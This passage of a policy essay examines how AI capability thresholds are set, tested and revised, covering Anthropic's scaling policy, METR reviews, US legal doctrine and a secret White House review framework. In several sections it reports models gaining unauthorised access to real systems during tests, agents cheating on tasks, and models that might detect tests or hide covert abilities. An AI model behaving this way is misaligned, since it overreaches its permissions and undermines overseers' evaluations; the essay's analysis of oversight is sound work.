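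These scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose ambitious criteria and assessed what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped the technology company G42 write its framework, which came third. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the state of the science can't explain all of the vagueness.

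Some companies have proposed numerical thresholds and later dropped them. An early OpenAI framework suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing key hacking tasks. Jackson and colleagues note that this figure later disappeared for unknown reasons. xAI put specific thresholds into a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. This shows why a company might prefer thresholds described in words, though it doesn't prove that xAI removed the numbers because of Grok 4.

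### More help than what?

A threshold based on uplift also needs a baseline against which to compare the model's help. Jackson and colleagues found that most frameworks leave the baseline unclear or compare a new model with existing AI systems rather than with what people could do without AI. They warn that this can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal.

Suppose 2% of novices could complete some dangerous task without AI, 8% could with last year's model, and 11% can with this year's. The new model adds three percentage points over last year's, which a company might consider too little to matter, but it adds nine points over no AI and makes success more than five times as likely. If each company compares every model only with the one before, the risk can grow a great deal without any release appearing to add much.

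A fixed date avoids this problem. OpenAI compares the speed of self-improvement with progress in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns work that a team could do with the model but that would "otherwise" take one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote suggests that "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. According to other footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and the harm would have to be at least comparable to COVID-19. Jackson and colleagues examined an older Anthropic policy, so their criticism applies less to this threshold than to the rest.

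They also suggest replacing yes-or-no thresholds with probability estimates from a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables such as the quality of a model's phishing emails and the attacker's skill. Analysts give each variable a probability and update it as evidence arrives. This would make assumptions easier to inspect, but experts would have to supply the probabilities where data are scarce, and someone would still have to decide what probability of harm is too high.

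### The changes of 2026

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The February rewrite changed what the company must do once a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now lists the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever its competitors do. It also recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt them alone.

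Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. This is a fair point about voluntary rules, but it supports having a law, which could bind competitors too.

Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for hacking. The 2025 version described the ability to automate destructive cyberattacks but assigned it no risk level. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their newest models in spring 2026 because of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic was right to act on a danger missing from its list of thresholds, but nobody could have predicted its decision from that list.

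In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, companies will generally modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model is plainly dangerous but doesn't meet the threshold as worded, he expects them to act anyway. He thinks companies' release decisions have mostly been good so far, but he would like them to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because commitments exist for such cases.

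### Weapons assistance, May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for its Claude Opus 4 model. The relevant threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time, the company could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore had to decide whether it could still show that the model was well short of the threshold, not whether the model had crossed it.

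Anthropic (2026) later reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these results didn't show that the risk was high, because a model can answer questions about biology without being able to guide a novice through the practical work. Anthropic also supported a large trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

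Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by adding the safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company judged the burden reasonable, even if the model turned out not to need them. At higher levels, the same caution could be far more burdensome. Anthropic cites a RAND report's conclusion that protection against theft by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible", so a developer who had to provide it whenever there was doubt might have to stop work.

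Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It found that this mostly didn't happen, partly because its own uncertainty about whether models had crossed the thresholds weakened its public case. Anthropic took precautions because it couldn't rule out that a threshold had been crossed, but this reasoning persuaded few others to do the same.

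### AI research, February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced, on thin evidence, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold at the time, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic would have had to make a case about much the same risks if the model had crossed the threshold, so it was already doing part of what the threshold would have required.

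Later that month Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's autonomy tests had saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees who had used the model, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to some unpublished material.

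METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to automate it fully.

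The sample size alone is a serious limitation. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all said that a model couldn't do a junior researcher's job, up to about 17% of all staff might disagree, at a 95% confidence level. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure opinions about the model, and employees of an AI company have a stake in the answer.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but by May it also had results from its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. Anthropic's decision was therefore probably right, but Anthropic hadn't shown that it was. A regulator who checked only whether companies decided correctly would have missed this lack of evidence.

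### AI research, August 2026

Anthropic's current threshold for AI research is much higher than entry-level work. The company will consider it met if its models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress would also meet it if automation could plausibly account for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

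"Double" here means making two years' progress in one. For example, if developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their methods 3 times as efficient, their effective computing power is multiplied by 3 × 3 = 9 each year. At double the speed, it would be multiplied by 9 × 9 = 81. This is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers pointed out that its wording was ambiguous.

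In July Anthropic revised the threshold again, to account for the possibility that AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose the easy improvements had run out, so that progress without AI would have fallen from ninefold a year to threefold, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the speed of progress, because a ninefold gain takes two years at the threefold rate. But progress would be no faster than before, so Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed. It wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

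The revision took effect on 8 July, one week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's August risk report, which concluded that no model had crossed the threshold. The report covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos 5, the earlier model it most resembled in general ability, scored 50.3%. But Mowshowitz notes that on a broader index of ability, Model 2 was ahead by only about a month's normal progress. Neither number measures how much faster Anthropic's research was going, so the company had to judge that separately.

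Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to a Benzinga story on Webull. Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that the company added to its products and systems. Anthropic was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. It had also rewritten the threshold in July, a week before applying it. The revision probably didn't change the outcome, since the company would have answered "no" even if it had only compared its progress with a world without AI tools, but given the timing, Anthropic can't expect outsiders to take that on trust.

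The policy also leaves the baseline open to argument. One required comparison is with the fastest progress Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. Someone has to decide when that help became significant. If AI was already speeding up research noticeably in 2025, for example, that year can't be part of the baseline.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic's trustees can ask for a review at other times, and the company can volunteer for one. But if the company wrongly concluded that a model fell below the threshold, it would not be required to undergo the review most likely to catch the mistake. Brundage and colleagues argue for regular outside audits partly because other industries have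 had poor results from "checking their own homework".

### METR's time horizon

METR has a more direct way to measure autonomy, which it introduced in March 2025. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. Skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
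2. A model attempts each task several times without human help.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success for any length of task.
4. METR reads off the length at which the curve passes 50%.

The curve has this form, where *t* is the human working time, *h* is the horizon and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

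When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The table shows the formula's results for an imaginary model with a 12-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6.

| Human working time | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 3.6 minutes | 99% |
| 2.4 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 152 hours | 10% |

The same model could therefore have a horizon of a few minutes or nearly four working weeks, depending on how reliable it has to be. METR publishes the 50% figure because it is easy to estimate, but a regulator worried about attackers, who can keep trying, should look at the lower success rates further down the table. There is less evidence for those longer horizons because few tasks that long exist.

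The horizon has grown very quickly. BestHub's *Anthropic Warns*, a second-hand account, gives four minutes for a Claude model from March 2024, an hour and a half for one from March 2025 and 12 hours for one from March 2026. The horizon therefore grew eightfold in the last year, doubling every four months on average. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary, by spring 2026 METR put the horizon of the best agents at two days or more, about the limit of what its tasks could measure. In June, METR (2026) reported that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks, such as recreating a complex program without seeing its code.

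Legislators could write a rule using this measure without defining autonomy philosophically. For example, they could require safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. But they would need longer tasks than METR had in early 2026, and they would have to specify which tasks to use and how skilled the people timed on them must be.

A model's time horizon also doesn't show how long the model actually runs, since it might finish a 12-hour task in minutes. The measure comes from software work, so a model with a long horizon could still be poor at negotiating or laboratory work. It also doesn't record whether a model is building a hospital's network or breaking into it. According to URIBurner's summary, 16% of the successes on hard tasks involved cheating. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) used time horizons only as background evidence about what the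 models could do and how prone they were to cheat, which seems about right.

### Why a tendency is harder to test

Some thresholds depend on what a model tends to do, such as evading human oversight, as well as what it can do. A single success is enough to show that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network. But a tendency depends on how often a model does something across all the situations it might meet, and nobody can list those situations in advance. Better elicitation doesn't solve this problem, because an evaluator who instructs a model to deceive her learns whether it can deceive and whether it follows instructions, but not whether it would have deceived her unprompted.

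Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). An outside company's misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. According to Mowshowitz, models had such access 141,006 times, so there was about one incident for every 47,000 opportunities. At that rate, a test with 10,000 runs would have about an 80% chance of finding nothing. Anthropic noticed the incidents only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI. The models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, where the behaviour might be much rarer and even harder to detect.

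A capable model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". A finding that a model is below a threshold is therefore least reliable for the models that most concern evaluators.

Anthropic partly avoids the problem by basing its threshold for misalignment (when a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend) on what a system can access and do. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and "subterfuge". The system's tendency to misbehave matters at the next stage, when the company has to argue that the system won't commit sabotage. This order is sensible because an inspector can check what a system has access to without knowing what it would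 do with that access. Because the threshold depends partly on access, a model can cross it without changing if the company gives the model more responsibility. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was more tentative, describing its misalignment thresholds as "exploratory" and for illustration only.

Another approach is to study what models have already done. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In June METR published a chart of incidents, rated by how deceptive the agent was and how far it "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended. Real incidents aren't artificial the way tests are, but companies have to notice and report them, and someone has to decide what counts as knowing.

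In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its argument that the risk is still low starts with what its models can do rather than what they tend to do. Anthropic thinks they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", because they do badly on tests that require them to hide their reasoning or disguise their actions. It accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but expects it to become less so. He also points out that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise the tests and hide those abilities.

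### Judgement without a definition of intelligence

A critic could read this history as proof that capability thresholds don't work as rules. People at Anthropic had to decide what an ambiguous laboratory trial meant, how much weight to give 16 colleagues' opinions, and what baseline to use for "double". They worked for a company that profits from releasing models, and they could change the thresholds' wording.

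A defender of capability thresholds could reply that none of these decisions required a definition of intelligence. Even with a perfect definition that every psychologist accepted, Anthropic still wouldn't have known in May 2025 whether a novice with Claude's help could make a weapon, because it lacked evidence about novices and laboratories. Nor would a better definition have fixed the small size of the staff survey.

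Both readings are largely correct, and the defender's reading shows that a threshold generally doesn't need an agreed theory of intelligence. The one partial exception is Anthropic's "double the rate of progress" threshold. It refers to "AI aggregate capabilities", so someone has to combine many abilities into a single measure, and a disagreement about which abilities count could change whether the threshold is judged to have been crossed. The thresholds for weapons and hacking don't have this problem, and neither does the question of whether models could replace the company's researchers.

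The critic's point matters more for the design of a law. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with uncertainty by requiring stricter safeguards unless the company could show that a model was well short of the threshold. A legislator could copy that rule, and nobody would have to prove that a dangerous ability exists. But the law would also have to specify what evidence is sufficient, because otherwise a developer could meet the requirement by surveying 16 employees.

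## Who sets and revises a threshold, and what courts require

If a law requires developers to prove their models safe, someone must decide what counts as proof, choose the tests, set the passing mark and change it as models improve. Legislators can do this themselves or leave it to officials, experts or companies, but American courts limit how much Congress can leave to an agency.

### Rules and standards

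In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because officials decide how fast is too fast before anyone drives, while a ban on excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards. A threshold of 10^26 operations is therefore a rule, and the EU's "high-impact capabilities" criterion is much closer to a standard.

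Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so Kaplow favours them for situations that come up often. Suppose officials spend $20 million developing a precise test for dangerous models, and classifying each model then costs $10,000. A vague standard costs only $1 million to write, but each classification costs $500,000 in legal and expert fees. The rule becomes cheaper overall once 39 models have been classified.

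This is a problem for capability thresholds, because few models reach the top tier and the tests go out of date. If officials had to redo the work every year, they would need 39 models a year to justify it, but by one count only a little over 30 models in total had passed the EU's 10^25 threshold by May 2026. The problem hardly affects compute thresholds, which take much less work to write.

Administrative cost matters, but so does how easily developers can work out what the law requires of them, and a clear number makes that easier. Under a vague standard, a cautious company might abandon harmless work, while a reckless one might go ahead despite the risk of breaking the law.

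### Fair warning

Severe penalties strengthen the case for a precise rule. Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. The law didn't specify what price was too high for the sugar the grocer had sold.

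*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is closer to the problem with AI. The Court struck down part of a law that gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk" of injury. The law required judges to imagine a typical instance of each crime and estimate how risky it was. The Court saw no general problem with asking juries whether someone's actual conduct created a substantial risk.

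A law against releasing a model that had already broken into a hospital's network would therefore be fairly safe in court. The Sanders–Casar bill is more vulnerable because it sets penalties of up to 20 years in prison over traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and a court would have to imagine how those traits might do so.

Courts tolerate more vagueness when a law only fines businesses, because companies can take legal advice and ask the regulator what the law means. A legislature could also let an agency decide whether a model is dangerous, and punish the developer only for disobeying the agency's order. Because the agency would first tell the developer its decision, the developer would have fair warning even if that decision depended on expert judgement.

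### The supercomputer speed limit

In the 1990s, the United States tried to regulate another fast-moving technology, computers, with a numerical threshold. It restricted exports of powerful machines, which foreign militaries could use to design weapons or break codes. Officials measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they could calculate from its specifications.

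From 1996, US exporters generally needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to a military buyer in countries such as China and Russia, or above 7,000 to a civilian buyer there. Ordinary computers soon reached these limits. In 1999 export controls treated Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer, and Apple ran an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. The US government raised the limits five times between July 1999 and January 2002, when they reached 190,000 MTOPS for both kinds of buyer. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Clinton administration had to keep revising the threshold to avoid harming American computer companies.

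Congress slowed the revisions with a 1997 law that made the president wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising the level at which exporters had to notify the government of certain sales. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

By then MTOPS was failing as a measure, because a buyer could link many cheap computers, each below the limit, and get the performance of a supercomputer. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that MTOPS was no longer a valid basis for the controls. The government didn't replace it until 2006, and *Legal Considerations* describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years.

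Distillation could make training compute a poor measure of capability, as clusters did to MTOPS, and benchmarks also become less useful over time. An agency therefore needs the power to change the measure as well as the number. The final version of California's SB 1047 would have let an agency change the number of operations, which is the easier part, but not replace operations with another measure. American courts, however, are more likely to question an agency's power if it covers both.

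### Revision in Brussels and Washington

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks or indicators when technical progress makes this necessary. It does so through a "delegated act", which changes or supplements non-essential parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The Commission consults experts from the member states and then sends the act to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the act within three months, or extend that period by another three. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts.

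The Commission could probably raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 within a year by this route, but it hadn't committed to a revision by April 2026.

An American agency usually has to make rules through "notice and comment". It publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments. After responding to them, it publishes the final rule and waits at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. According to *Legal Considerations*, the process takes from several months to several years. A review by a White House office typically adds several more months for rules with large economic effects. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in eight months, so a benchmark could become useless while an agency was still responding to comments about it.

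An agency can move faster by skipping some or all of the steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also speed up the process by setting a deadline or shortening the comment period, or it can write the adjustment into the law. For example, companies must report mergers above a value that Congress set at $50 million in 2000, and the Federal Trade Commission adjusts the figure every year in line with national output. AI has no index of progress that people trust as much as national output.

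Public comment delays a threshold but can also improve it, since outsiders may know about models or tests that officials have overlooked.

### How small is a small electric motor?

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, American judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and follow the agency's interpretation only if its reasoning persuades them.

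*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. A federal energy-efficiency law covers "small electric motors", but its definition is too imprecise to settle every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule that included motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors between 1 and 3 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. In 2011 a federal court ruled for the department because the statute was ambiguous about these motors and the department's interpretation was reasonable.

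Under *Loper Bright*, the department might well lose. The statute requires it to set testing requirements and efficiency standards for small electric motors, but doesn't explicitly tell it to define those motors. The department could argue that Congress implicitly gave it this power. If the judges disagreed, they would compare the department's definition with the manufacturers' and choose the one more faithful to the statute.

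A law on "frontier models" could run into the same problem. Suppose Congress required audits of "the most capable general-purpose models", and an agency interpreted this as any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. If the thirtieth-best model exceeded that threshold, its developer could argue that "most capable" refers to rank, and that a model outperformed by 29 others doesn't qualify. Judges would have to decide which interpretation was better, and would give weight to the agency's technical expertise only if they found it persuasive.

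The outcome would depend heavily on how Congress had worded the agency's powers:

| What the statute provides | What a court would probably do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A general definition of "frontier model", with no mention of an agency's power to refine it | Choose what it considers the best interpretation | The agency's threshold could fail at the first challenge |
| Power for an agency to set the number of training operations | Accept the agency's number if it is well reasoned | The agency might be unable to switch to capability tests |
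| Power for an agency to define the term and update it, using compute, capability tests or other evidence of listed dangers | Accept a well-reasoned definition within those limits | Officials get more power, which may bring constitutional challenges |

Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in *Loper Bright*, warned that courts would now play a leading role in deciding "what rules are going to constrain the development of A.I." *Legal Considerations* argues that she probably overstated the effect, because Congress can still give an agency explicit authority to define a term. This is right, but legislators would need to foresee which terms will become unclear, and agencies may regulate more timidly to avoid lawsuits.

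### How much Congress can delegate

Giving an agency broad powers raises a constitutional question, because the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can let an agency make rules only if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under this doctrine in only two cases, both in 1935, and it has accepted guidance as vague as an instruction to be "generally fair and equitable".

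*Legal Considerations* predicted that the Court might soon adopt a stricter test. In June 2025 the Court declined to do so in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, upholding a federal telephone and internet subsidy scheme by six votes to three.

Congress must still give more guidance when it hands over more power. In 2001 the Court remarked that Congress needn't tell officials how to define "country elevators", a kind of grain store, but must give substantial guidance on air-quality standards that affect the whole economy. A definition of "frontier model" is closer to the first case if it only determines who files a report, but would be closer to the second if it determined who could sell AI.

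The major questions doctrine is a greater risk for AI rules. Under it, courts won't read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised it. The Supreme Court first invoked the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants.

*Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical statute that creates a licensing system for frontier models and lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, set and update the "technical conditions" for coverage. The bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years. Developers then learn to build very capable models with little compute, so the bureau adds a capability threshold. Developers could challenge the change by arguing that Congress never clearly authorised licensing based on such subjective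 criteria, and a court sceptical of regulation might agree.

The switch from compute to capability would therefore be the easiest step to challenge in court, even though the history of MTOPS suggests that an agency will eventually need to change its measure. Congress could reduce the risk of a successful challenge by authorising capability tests from the start, even if the agency began by counting operations. It could also list the dangers the tests should address, which would give the agency an intelligible principle. These doctrines apply to federal agencies, so they wouldn't stop Congress from writing the threshold into law.

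### The order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409 avoids most of these legal problems because it imposes no duty on developers. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency before setting the threshold for hacking ability. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian body that includes CAISI, has only a consulting role in designing the system.

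Developers who take part can help the government choose which "trusted partners" get early access. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, and it creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

The order classifies the process for testing hacking ability. It is less clear on whether the threshold is also classified, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it is, and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Public reports don't identify the tests or the threshold.

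The voluntary testing framework isn't classified, but the White House chose not to publish it. An official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

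The most detailed account of its contents comes from people briefed at the White House, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The order itself mentions only hacking ability, but if this account is right, coverage depends on what a model can do, how it compares with its rivals, and how its developer releases it.

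According to the same report, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model during the 30-day review, and it would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. Later submission makes the test results more relevant to the public product but leaves less time to deal with any danger found.

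### The exemption for open models

The exemption for cheaper open models seems to depend on openness rather than price, based on what three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp and colleagues. Open models didn't match the best American closed models at the time, and many come from Chinese developers, who might well ignore a voluntary American review. A review limited to American open models could disadvantage their developers without keeping open models out of circulation.

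The exemption for open models matters only when one is good enough at hacking to cross the capability threshold, since models too weak to be dangerous will fall below it anyway. Review before release would be most valuable for the models that cross it. A company can restrict access to a closed model after discovering a problem, but it can't recall copies of an open model that people have downloaded, and users can remove the model's safeguards. The exemption may make sense as industrial policy, but it fits badly with a threshold based on danger.

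### Is the framework voluntary?

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) calls the framework "so-called voluntary" and argues that officials now control which AI products reach the market and who can use them. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) had reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 1 September, Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the scheme. The group argued in its complaint (Protect Democracy, 2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review.

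Courts could examine a published agency rule much more closely than informal pressure from the White House, because a company that cooperates for fear of losing government contracts may have no formal decision to challenge. Under federal law, an agency generally can't enforce a rule it should have published but didn't, except against someone who had actual notice of it, so a secret threshold would be a poor basis for fines or a ban.

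### What needs to stay secret

Secret tests are harder to game because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, either to raise its score or to lower it. Attackers might also get ideas from published hacking tests.

These advantages are smaller in a voluntary system, because developers can decline the review. Developers who do take part can ask about one model after another and gradually learn roughly where the threshold is from the answers, which outsiders don't see.

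Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Researchers could check SWE-bench Verified for leaked questions because its problems were public. If the NSA's test marks correct attacks as failures, or gives models too little time, very few people will be able to notice.

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked the president to publish the framework. The groups ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government may need to withhold some parts, but argued that the standards, requirements and structure should be public. They also warned that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them capture the regulator. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were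 largely left out of the preview.

The government's secrecy has some precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency either. The Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. That risk is a reason to protect the test data but not to hide the criteria.

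Officials could keep the questions secret and publish most of the rest, much as examiners publish a syllabus and sample papers. For a hacking test, they could state what kinds of systems the model attacks, what tools and how many attempts it gets, and what counts as success. Whether to publish the passing mark is a harder question, because a developer who knew it could aim to score just below it. Security-cleared auditors who report to Congress could check the secret parts, and officials could release questions once they stopped using them.

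### Definitional sovereignty

People outside the United States have even less say over American thresholds, although the same models affect them. In a preprint, Aguilera Briones proposes the term "definitional sovereignty" for a society's ability to contest, certify and revise the technological categories it imports. Aguilera Briones argues that most countries are "definition-takers" that must govern AI using terms foreign laboratories and governments chose.

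If legislators in Chile copied the American threshold of 10^26 operations, they would also copy a judgement about which companies should bear the burden of regulation, made by people who weren't thinking about Chile. A model below the threshold that handled most of the country's welfare claims might matter much more to Chileans. Aguilera Briones would have the legislators ask who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result, and who may revise it.

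The same questions apply to proposals from AI companies. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in the same week as the June order. Aguilera Briones doesn't think a company's interest in a definition makes the definition wrong, but compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. This is a good reason to have someone outside the company check the definition.

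The argument is most convincing for AGI, because people disagree about what the term means. It is less convincing for hacking, since a Chilean and an American can usually agree on whether a model has broken into a network. But they may still disagree about how much risk to accept or which networks matter most.

Defenders of expert bodies reply that this kind of contest takes too long. A test may be out of date within months, and many countries lack the engineers or the access to unreleased models needed to design their own. Developers would also face dozens of different thresholds, and could use each consultation to delay regulation.

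This is a strong argument for letting experts act first, but not for making their decisions final. An agency could issue a temporary threshold immediately and take comments afterwards. The threshold would expire after a year unless the agency justified keeping it. A country without its own laboratory could adopt the EU's threshold and keep the right to depart from it. Public debates about which harms to prevent and how much risk to accept could happen less often than experts replace the tests, since those judgements don't go out of date every six months.

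### Who should decide what

| Who decides | Example | How quickly the threshold can change | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The 10^26 threshold in Illinois | Only through a new law | Voters, and courts on constitutional grounds |
| Civilian agency | The European Commission's power over the 10^25 threshold | Within months, if officials act | Parliament, national governments and courts |
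| Security agency | The NSA's threshold for hacking | Whenever the director decides | Participating developers, informally |
| Expert panel | The EU's scientific panel, which alerts the Commission to dangerous models | Quickly, but its advice isn't binding | The officials it advises |
| Company | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Five versions between February and July 2026 | Mainly the company's own board and trustees |
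| Outside evaluator | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Quickly, but it can't change the company's threshold | The company, which can refuse access |

A legislature can divide the job of setting and revising a threshold. Elected legislators have the best claim to decide which harms matter and who should pay to prevent them, but they are poorly placed to choose a benchmark that may be obsolete before the next election. Experts can judge whether a test measures hacking ability, though their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. An agency can combine legislators' authority with experts' knowledge, provided that Congress has clearly given it the power to change both the threshold number and the metric it applies to.

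Developers know their models best, so any workable system will rely on them for evidence. But they also profit from lenient decisions, which is why the FRONTIER Act would bring in licensed outside organisations to assess the largest developers' safeguards. Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to many risky mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators to developers and paying them from a levy on the industry. Evaluators would also need a legal right to see unpublished test results, because a developer that could refuse access after a critical review could easily deter further criticism.
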